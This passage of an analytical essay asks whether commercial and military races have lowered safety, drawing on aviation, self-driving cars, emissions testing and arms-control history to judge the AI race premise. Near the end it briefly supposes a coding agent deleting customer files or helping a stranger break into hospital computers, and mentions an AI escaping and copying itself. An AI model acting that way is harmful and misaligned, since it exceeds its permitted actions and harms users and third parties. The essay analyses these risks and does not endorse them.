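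Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race experiment whose results can be compared with these predictions. After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time in the group where the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in the groups where it was 60 and 90 percent.

Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. If players never change their move, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 percent, and none of the three groups was in that range. At 10 percent the players were better off if both were unsafe, and at 60 and 90 percent they were in an assurance game.

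Players facing a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent therefore had good reason to play safe with a partner they trusted, but they made the unsafe choice more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies spread when people imitate successful players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main version of this model predicts unsafe choices about 2 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 90 percent. Allowing for much more random behaviour brought the model closer to what people did.

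So people may fail to achieve joint restraint even when the danger is high enough to make it in their own interest. This supports the race premise, with some reservations. Each point was worth only two pence, and unsafe play put only the player's own earnings at risk. Participants could not talk to each other or sign an agreement. The drop from 64 to 56 percent is hard to interpret, because the researchers added the 10 percent group later and it had a different mix of nationalities.

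Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same game under identical rules, so the differences in their choices came from the models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 83 percent of the time.

The description of the company's executive could also change the results. When GPT-5-nano led a race with three to five players, it chose the unsafe option 6 percent of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63 percent of the time if it described a risk-loving one. This counts against the claim that it makes no difference who is in charge, at least if companies hand such decisions to AI agents.

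However, the AI players may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. They did not run that full test on the seven models they compared with people. Unsafe play also did not rise steadily as the number of AI players increased from three to five, although Armstrong and colleagues' model would usually predict a rise.

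## Has commercial competition made other engineered products less safe?

Aircraft makers, carmakers and testing garages have all had to choose between speed and safety under pressure from rivals. Their decisions put lives at risk, and in the worst cases investigators later read the internal memos. But competition may not be to blame for an accident, since regulators may have been weak, managers may have hidden what they knew, or the company may have cut costs when no competitor was forcing it to.

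### The DC-10 cargo door

In the early 1970s three American companies were selling wide-body airliners to a market that could support only two. Boeing's 747 was already established, so McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 were competing for the remaining place, as John Fielder's *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on engineering ethics, explains.

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its *Aircraft Accident Report*, attributed this to latches that had not engaged properly, in a door whose design let it appear closed when it was not. When the air rushed out of the hold, the cabin floor above collapsed and damaged the control cables running through it. The plane was lightly loaded, and the crew landed it with all 67 people alive.

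The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, drafted an airworthiness directive but never issued it. The directive would have been public and legally binding, and Fielder notes that it would have helped Lockheed by drawing attention to the DC-10's problem. Instead, the head of the FAA made a "gentleman's agreement" that McDonnell Douglas would fix the door through service bulletins sent only to DC-10 owners.

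Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo about the door. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that he expected airlines to lose planes during the DC-10's working life unless the design changed. Convair's managers did not pass on the warning. Convair's contract required it to raise objections at the design stage or pay for any changes needed later.

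On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. This time the plane was full. The floor collapsed, the controls failed and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records showed every modification to the door as complete, but the company had never fitted a plate meant to stop people from forcing the handle shut.

According to the FAA's account of the crash, French investigators blamed the design of the door, the missing plate, badly adjusted parts and the fact that no one on the ground had checked the lock pins through a viewing port. They added that the Windsor accident had already revealed all these risks. They wanted regulators to use binding directives whenever safety was at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

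The rivalry with Lockheed explains why McDonnell Douglas wanted to avoid publicity, but not why the FAA went along. Fielder attributes this to the FAA's legal duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe. A stricter regulator could have kept competition out of the decision by issuing a directive, which would have bound airlines whatever McDonnell Douglas wanted. Convair kept quiet because of a dispute over who would pay, which could have happened without competition from Lockheed. The missing plate was a factory error, though haste may have made it more likely.

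Lockheed faced the same pressure and built a plane that was safer in at least one respect. The L-1011 had four independent hydraulic systems, one with a valve that could stop a leak, while the DC-10 had three and no such valve. In 1989 a disintegrating engine disabled all three systems on a United Airlines DC-10, and 111 people died in the crash landing in Iowa. The rivalry therefore had not ruled out a safer design. McDonnell Douglas won the contest, but this is weak evidence that Lockheed lost because of safety, since the L-1011 was also late after its engine maker, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in 1971.

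### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but in 2011, after American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus, it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The bigger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

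In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, on Lion Air flight 610. The plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another faulty reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. The committee's report, prepared by its Democratic majority staff, listed this as one of five causes of the 737 MAX crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the others as faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led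 to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and Boeing employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf had failed to report problems. The committee concluded that the crashes were not "the result of a singular failure" (quoted in Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

Competition probably had its clearest effect on pilot training. An airline that already flew 737s would have had to retrain its pilots if it switched to Airbus, so Boeing could win orders by keeping the MAX as close as possible to the older model. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required simulator training. That gave Boeing a strong reason to play down the MCAS software, which most pilots had never heard of before the first crash.

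But Boeing could easily have afforded more caution. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares, so it did not have to rely on one sensor to survive. Competition with Airbus also doesn't explain why the plane kept flying after the first crash. Good Morning America reported that the FAA estimated the MAX fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years, if nobody changed MCAS. The FAA let airlines keep using the plane while Boeing worked on a fix.

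### Self-driving cars

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and by 2016 Uber was testing its own self-driving cars on public roads. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

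Engineers had disabled the car's emergency brake partly because of rivalry, but other decisions are harder to trace to a competitor. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which would have saved money even if Waymo had not existed.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco. It began charging for driverless rides there in 2022, and in August 2023 regulators allowed it and Waymo to do so throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

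Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators thought the company had misrepresented safety information. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Competition may have made Cruise keener to expand, but a company without competitors would also have wanted to keep its permits.

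Waymo took longer, opening a driverless service to the public in a Phoenix suburb in 2020 and to anyone in San Francisco only in 2024. By then Uber had sold its self-driving unit, and at the end of that year General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Waymo therefore comes close to being a counterexample to the race premise, a company that held back under competition and did not lose.

Waymo is an imperfect example because it had a long head start and a rich parent company that could wait for revenue, while Uber and Cruise were trying to catch up. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind also tended to take more risks. Waymo's success suggests that a leader can be cautious and still compete, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company in third place can.

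### What happens when the amount of competition changes?

A better test compares many similar organisations that face different amounts of competition. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues did this with 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed and then earn money from repairing those cars in later years.

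An additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, one extra competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and further competitors kept raising the pass rate up to about the sixth.

Garages in crowded areas might be more lenient for other reasons, such as mechanics learning tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that tested only the vehicles of their own city government, university or utility. These garages had no customers to lose, and having other garages nearby did not make them more lenient. This makes competition a much more likely explanation than location.

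But competition accounted for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York had estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Some of that fraud may be due to competition from garages farther away, which a count of nearby garages leaves out. But a mechanic may also pass a car as a favour to a regular customer who has no other garage to go to.

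Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied a contest much more like AI research, in which biologists race to be first to publish a protein's three-dimensional structure. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion. They used facts known before the work began to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure, and treated this prediction as a measure of how attractive the project was.

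Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of attractiveness with those at the 10th. The more attractive structures were over 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same pattern appeared across different projects by the same lead scientist, so it was not simply due to careless scientists choosing exciting proteins.

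The attractive proteins might still have been harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures and who seldom published papers about them. In these groups too, the more attractive proteins had lower-quality structures, but the decline was less steep. The difference between the two kinds of laboratory suggests that competition lowered the quality of the most attractive structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.

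A survey experiment by Hill and Stein had a similar result. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody else was. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but they scored only about 3 percent lower on an index of planned quality checks.

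Structures that really were the subject of a race had almost the same quality as those that were not, which seems to contradict the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, whom they often cannot see, and that an actual race is a poor guide to that fear. This is plausible and fits the idea that race pressure depends on what people expect, but it also makes the size of the effect harder to estimate.

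Later scientists made up about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the structures again. Each attempt costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. In return, the first results came sooner.

### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government controlled which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Deregulation then let them compete on price, and many people feared that they would cut spending on maintenance and training. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, so deregulation was close to a test of what happens when competition increases but safety regulation remains.

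Airline safety kept improving after 1978. Rose (1991) found in *Fear of Flying?* that accident rates stayed close to the trend of the previous two decades. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, whose work Rose reviewed, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents caused by equipment failure fell by 71 percent, compared with 54 percent for all accidents. If airlines had been neglecting maintenance, equipment failure should have caused a larger share of accidents than before.

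Deregulation may also have saved lives on the roads. Because fares fell, some people flew who would otherwise have driven, which is much more dangerous. One estimate was that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but noted that even a fifth of that number would exceed the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

Better aircraft and air traffic control were making flying safer anyway, so competition could have slowed the improvement a little without anyone noticing. Accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, although Rose thought four years was too short to draw conclusions. The evidence rules out the large decline in safety that critics had feared.

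### Are AI arms races an ordinary problem?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies are in much the same position as these older industries. They define an arms race as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight and control. They worry more about how particular applications are deployed than about how new methods are developed, and they don't analyze military AI.

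They accept that races to the bottom are common. Their examples include fire safety in American clothing factories, food safety in meatpacking, and nineteenth-century steamboats and mines. In each case, they argue, companies could make others bear the cost of poor safety, and customers or workers could not easily judge the danger. The race ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Governments can inspect how a company works, make it liable for the harm it causes, or require labels and certificates that tell buyers what they are getting.

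Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of competition rewarding safety. Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Uber and Cruise failed. They think safety was part of the reason, and Cruise's loss of its permits supports this. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was aggressive and still in business when they wrote. General Motors also said it ended Cruise's robotaxi work because of the cost of expansion and growing competition.

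Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of a market that did not reward safety. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car hits someone, people know within hours which company made it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so no single company suffers much for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want each sector to have its own rules.

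They apply similar reasoning to countries. A government that lets companies use unsafe AI will mostly hurt its own citizens, so it has little to gain from relaxing its rules. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations. Yet fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe, and a failure of widely used software could spread across borders much faster.

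### Three reasons AI might be different

The first difficulty is that harm often falls on outsiders. A driver who gets a dirty car through its emissions test saves money while everyone else breathes the exhaust, and carmakers have had a similar incentive. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. An AI model that readily helps criminals may likewise suit its paying customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that liability can make the company pay, which is right if a court can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford the damages.

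Even airline passengers, whose lives are at stake, punish an unsafe company less than one might expect. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the plane for two weeks, but bookings were almost back to normal within eight weeks. Rose reviewed a study of 62 fatal accidents in which the airline's value fell by an average of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Preventing one such accident every 20 years would therefore be worth only $600,000 a year to shareholders.

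Regulators can impose a much larger penalty. When an engine came off an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in 1979 and 273 people died, McDonnell Douglas lost about a tenth of its market value in four days. It lost roughly another tenth when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Investors may have worried more about regulators than about how passengers would react. If so, the self-driving example depends heavily on California's power to take Cruise's cars off the road, and competition could reward AI safety in the same way only if regulators had similar power over AI models.

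Some harms also take so long to appear that a company can win a market first. The garages' customers knew within minutes whether their cars had passed, but the effects of the pollution took years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators may be too slow if people adopt AI quickly, but wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. That claim has become harder to maintain now that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code.

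The most serious objection is that some accidents may be too large to learn from. Fielder mentions that critics of the FAA speak of "tombstone technology", meaning that safety rules change only after enough people have died. Much of the airlines' long improvement in safety came this way, as investigators studied each crash and the next plane was a little safer. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, and Boeing then changed the software. If the first serious failure of an AI system were irreversible, nobody would have the chance to build a safer version.

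Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it would be little consolation for a careless company to go out of business if it took civilisation down with it. They propose preventing any one company from becoming that powerful, and they treat an AI that escapes and copies itself as a separate and speculative risk. How well other industries serve as a guide therefore depends on how likely such a failure is. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology has, in which case the record of other industries would be less useful. But most AI failures so far have been small enough to study, and the comparison is reasonable for those.

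### When does competition lower or raise safety?

Competition's effect on safety depends more on what customers want than on how many companies compete for them. Drivers in New York preferred lenient garages, so competition made the tests worse. Airline passengers want to avoid crashes, and they know which airline they are flying with. Competition for them can reward safety, even if they soon forget a crash.

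Rules that are hard to evade can also stop competition from doing harm. New York's test for cars built from 1996 to 2000 was easier to falsify than its test for newer cars. Each additional competitor raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate, even though the same garages tested both. Stricter rules also made commuter airlines safer. In 1978 the FAA raised its requirements for their pilots, maintenance and equipment, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half while deregulation was giving them more routes.

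A company's finances affect how much risk it takes. In an earlier study of 35 US airlines, Rose found that when an airline's profit margin was five percentage points higher, its fatal accident rate the following year was more than 15 percent lower. The link was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed at the largest. Competition that brings companies close to bankruptcy is therefore more dangerous than competition that leaves them with healthy profits, which may do little damage.

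New companies can also be riskier. In New York, each additional competitor had about four times as much effect on garages in their first year of testing as on established ones. Most new garages closed within two years, so they had little reputation to protect. After deregulation, new airlines had about the same total accident rate as established ones but a higher rate of fatal accidents. That comparison is shaky, since only three of the 19 new airlines that Barnett and Higgins studied had any passenger deaths.

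Competition can make an AI developer's product safer in some ways and less safe in others. If its coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and may switch to a competitor, so the developer has a reason to fix the problem. But the customer may never know if the same agent helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers. Competition is most likely to worsen failures that customers don't see when safety tests are easy to game and nobody has the power to withdraw the model. An inspector with limited time should probably start with developers that are behind their rivals and running out of money.

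## When have rivals held back a profitable or powerful technology?

Parliament could pass laws that bound every pottery, and the FAA could ground every DC-10. Other rivals have had no authority over them, or one that could not see what they were doing. Cases where such rivals held back bear on step 4 of the race premise, that rivals cannot make binding agreements, and step 5, that whoever holds back loses.

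The table compares six cases using rough answers to five questions: how strong the incentive to go ahead was, how many rivals there were, whether they could see each other cheating, whether a substitute did much the same job, and who bore the burden of restraint.

| Case | Incentive | Rivals | Could others see cheating? | Substitute | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientific fame, little money yet | Dozens of laboratories | Partly, once results came out | Safer experiments | Ambitious biologists, through delay |
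| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | Moderate | A few large producers | Yes, by sampling the air | Yes, at a higher price | Buyers, and rich countries through a fund |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Strong | Three, later five | Yes | Underground tests | Weapons laboratories, slightly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Doubtful | Two main ones | No | Nuclear weapons | The side that kept its word, slightly |
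| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Strong | Two | Only a test | Large atomic bombs | Nobody, since nobody held back |
| Gene-edited babies | Small so far | Many clinics | Often not | Embryo screening | A few couples |

### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method and were among those with the most to gain from going ahead. As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause.

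About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw grants from anyone who broke them.

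The pause delayed most laboratories by only about seven months, and there was hardly any industry yet to lose money. A harder test came when several teams raced to clone the insulin gene, which was obviously worth a lot. In 1977 a group in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had approved it, then destroyed the clones and started again. The next year a Harvard team took its work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England, while Genentech, a new company, won the race using synthetic DNA, which was subject to looser rules. The guidelines held during a commercial race, with one known violation. But they also affected who won, and biologists were starting to think the danger was smaller than they had feared, which made the rules easier to keep and later to relax.

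### DuPont changes its position

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed harm, but disputed the evidence for more than a decade and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980.

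DuPont came out in support of international limits on CFCs in 1986. It had said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but they would cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A limit that applied only in the United States would also have shifted sales to European producers. DuPont's position was nearly the same as that of the Staffordshire potteries, which wanted a rule that bound their competitors too.

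Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Countries that joined could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out unattractive. DuPont still resisted a complete ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Within three weeks, after a NASA panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

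DuPont's motives are hard to separate. It expected to sell the substitutes, it feared lawsuits, and the evidence against CFCs had become stronger. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so giving them up left most of its business intact. The clearest lesson from the case is that cheating can be detected, because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, and producers can't hide gas that has already leaked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

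### Tests that everyone could detect

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within two weeks. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because these were hard to tell from small earthquakes and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

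So the parties gave up the tests that others could detect and kept the ones that were easier to hide. Fallout over the northern hemisphere dropped, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and weapons kept improving. France and China refused to sign and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The three signatories still kept to the treaty, probably because underground testing was a good enough substitute and France and China were far behind.

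A ban on all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. It has never formally come into force, yet North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a full test between 1999 and 2025. The older nuclear powers had already exploded dozens or hundreds of bombs each and could use the data in computer simulations, so they lost little by stopping.

### A treaty that one side broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before there was any treaty. Most governments later joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the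 leak until 1992.

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) says Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would also cheat on the ban. If that was the main reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union spent nearly two decades racing an American programme that had already closed. Inspections might have helped as much by reassuring Soviet leaders about the Americans as by exposing the Soviet laboratories. But bureaucratic momentum may explain the Soviet programme as much as fear does, since it employed many scientists and officers.

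The Biological Weapons Convention failed as an agreement, but that failure supports the race premise less than it seems to. The United States held back from biological weapons for twenty years while the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, yet it did not lose the Cold War or, as far as anyone can tell, much bargaining power. Its nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack about as well as biological weapons would have.

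### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. An American intelligence report from earlier that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Some physicists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, potentially a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

In October the General Advisory Committee to the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present thought that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted first to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test even without inspectors. The majority thought that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen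 bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.

By the five questions, the hydrogen bomb was one of the more promising cases for restraint. It involved two rivals, a breach would probably have been detected, and a substitute existed. Yet Truman ordered work on the bomb in January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviets could build one too. The United States set off its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

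Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the two countries were not in an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to, because the Soviet Union would have rushed to build the bomb whatever it expected the United States to do. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the same possibility about AI.

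Sakharov's testimony suggests that a mutual pledge would probably have failed, but it doesn't show that the Americans would have lost by waiting for a Soviet test. They had hundreds of atomic bombs by the end of 1950, while the Soviets had a handful, and in 1952 they tested an ordinary fission bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The case shows that the Americans rejected a proposal for restraint because they feared a rival. Since they never tried the pledge, we can only guess whether restraint itself would have failed.

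### Gene-edited babies

Editing the genes of an embryo changes every cell of the child and can affect the child's descendants. Many countries banned it long before anyone could do it well. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. His application for ethical approval, which *MIT Technology Review* found, mentioned growing global competition in gene editing. Several American scientists had known of his plans and not stopped him. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years in 2019, and China later made the practice a crime.

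When He Jiankui broke the norm against making gene-edited babies, other laboratories did not rush to follow. A Russian biologist who wanted to be next did not get permission, and no clinic is known to have copied He in the years that followed. The usual explanation is norms and the fear of prison, but demand was also weak. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV, and couples at risk of having a child with an inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead. The restraint may therefore end if someone develops a better product. By late 2025 at least one American start-up had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos safely, including from well-known figures in the technology industry.

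### The German bomb

Restraint is hardest when people believe that a dangerous rival is close behind, and that belief can be wrong. The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton assumed the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues, an assumption that also supported his case for more money.

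At almost the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too long. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that Germany never started a bomb programme, only research on nuclear power. One estimate puts Germany's wartime nuclear budget at 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, about 500 times as much at the 1940 exchange rate. But Popp and his co-authors think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 and 1940 but became less so as evidence came in.

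British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, scientists who had followed the Allied armies into Europe found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

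Work on the bomb continued after Germany was no longer competing to build one. Wellerstein names Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos at that point. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use what they made.

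So a mostly one-sided race produced the most dangerous weapon built up to that time. This partly supports the race premise, since fear of a rival was enough to start the project. It also undermines the premise, because from 1944 no competitor was going to overtake the Americans, and they still did not slow down. The war with Japan, the prospect of rivalry with Moscow and the momentum of a project that employed nearly half a million people over its life were enough to keep it going.

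Belfield suggests that, without the mistake, nuclear weapons might have come perhaps a decade later, after Stalin's death, when the chances of international control would have been better. Any such claim is speculative. Stalin would have known that a bomb was possible, and American officials had their own reasons to want one.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. American analysts accepted the claim, and many people concluded that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground.

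*Closing the Missile Gap*, a history by Parkinson and Potter that the CIA released in 2011, compares what American intelligence forecast in early 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

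There was early evidence against the missile gap. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had made 25 test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 the panel had expected, and decided that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. A year later American analysts admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they could not identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range, but their forecasts still ranged from 200 to 700 launchers by mid-1963. Unlike Groves on Germany, the head of Army intelligence objected that failing to find missiles was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates.

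The Air Force, which would operate most of America's missiles, tended to produce the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy forecast in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 50 ICBMs by the middle of 1961, while the CIA forecast 150 and the Air Force 200. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high. Politicians also had little reason to prefer lower numbers. When Allen Dulles, the CIA director, presented a reduced estimate in January 1960, senators questioned him for most of a day about why he had changed his yardstick. John F. Kennedy campaigned that autumn on the claim that the country was falling behind.

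In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, based on new intelligence that included photographs from the first spy satellites. It also predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual figure was 91. The Air Force still disagreed and expected about 250.

Soviet leaders decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had worked seventy-hour weeks believing he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. Belfield recounts that Ellsberg later wrote that the new figures made him question everything he had assumed about Soviet aims, because a government bent on conquest would have built missiles while it had the chance.

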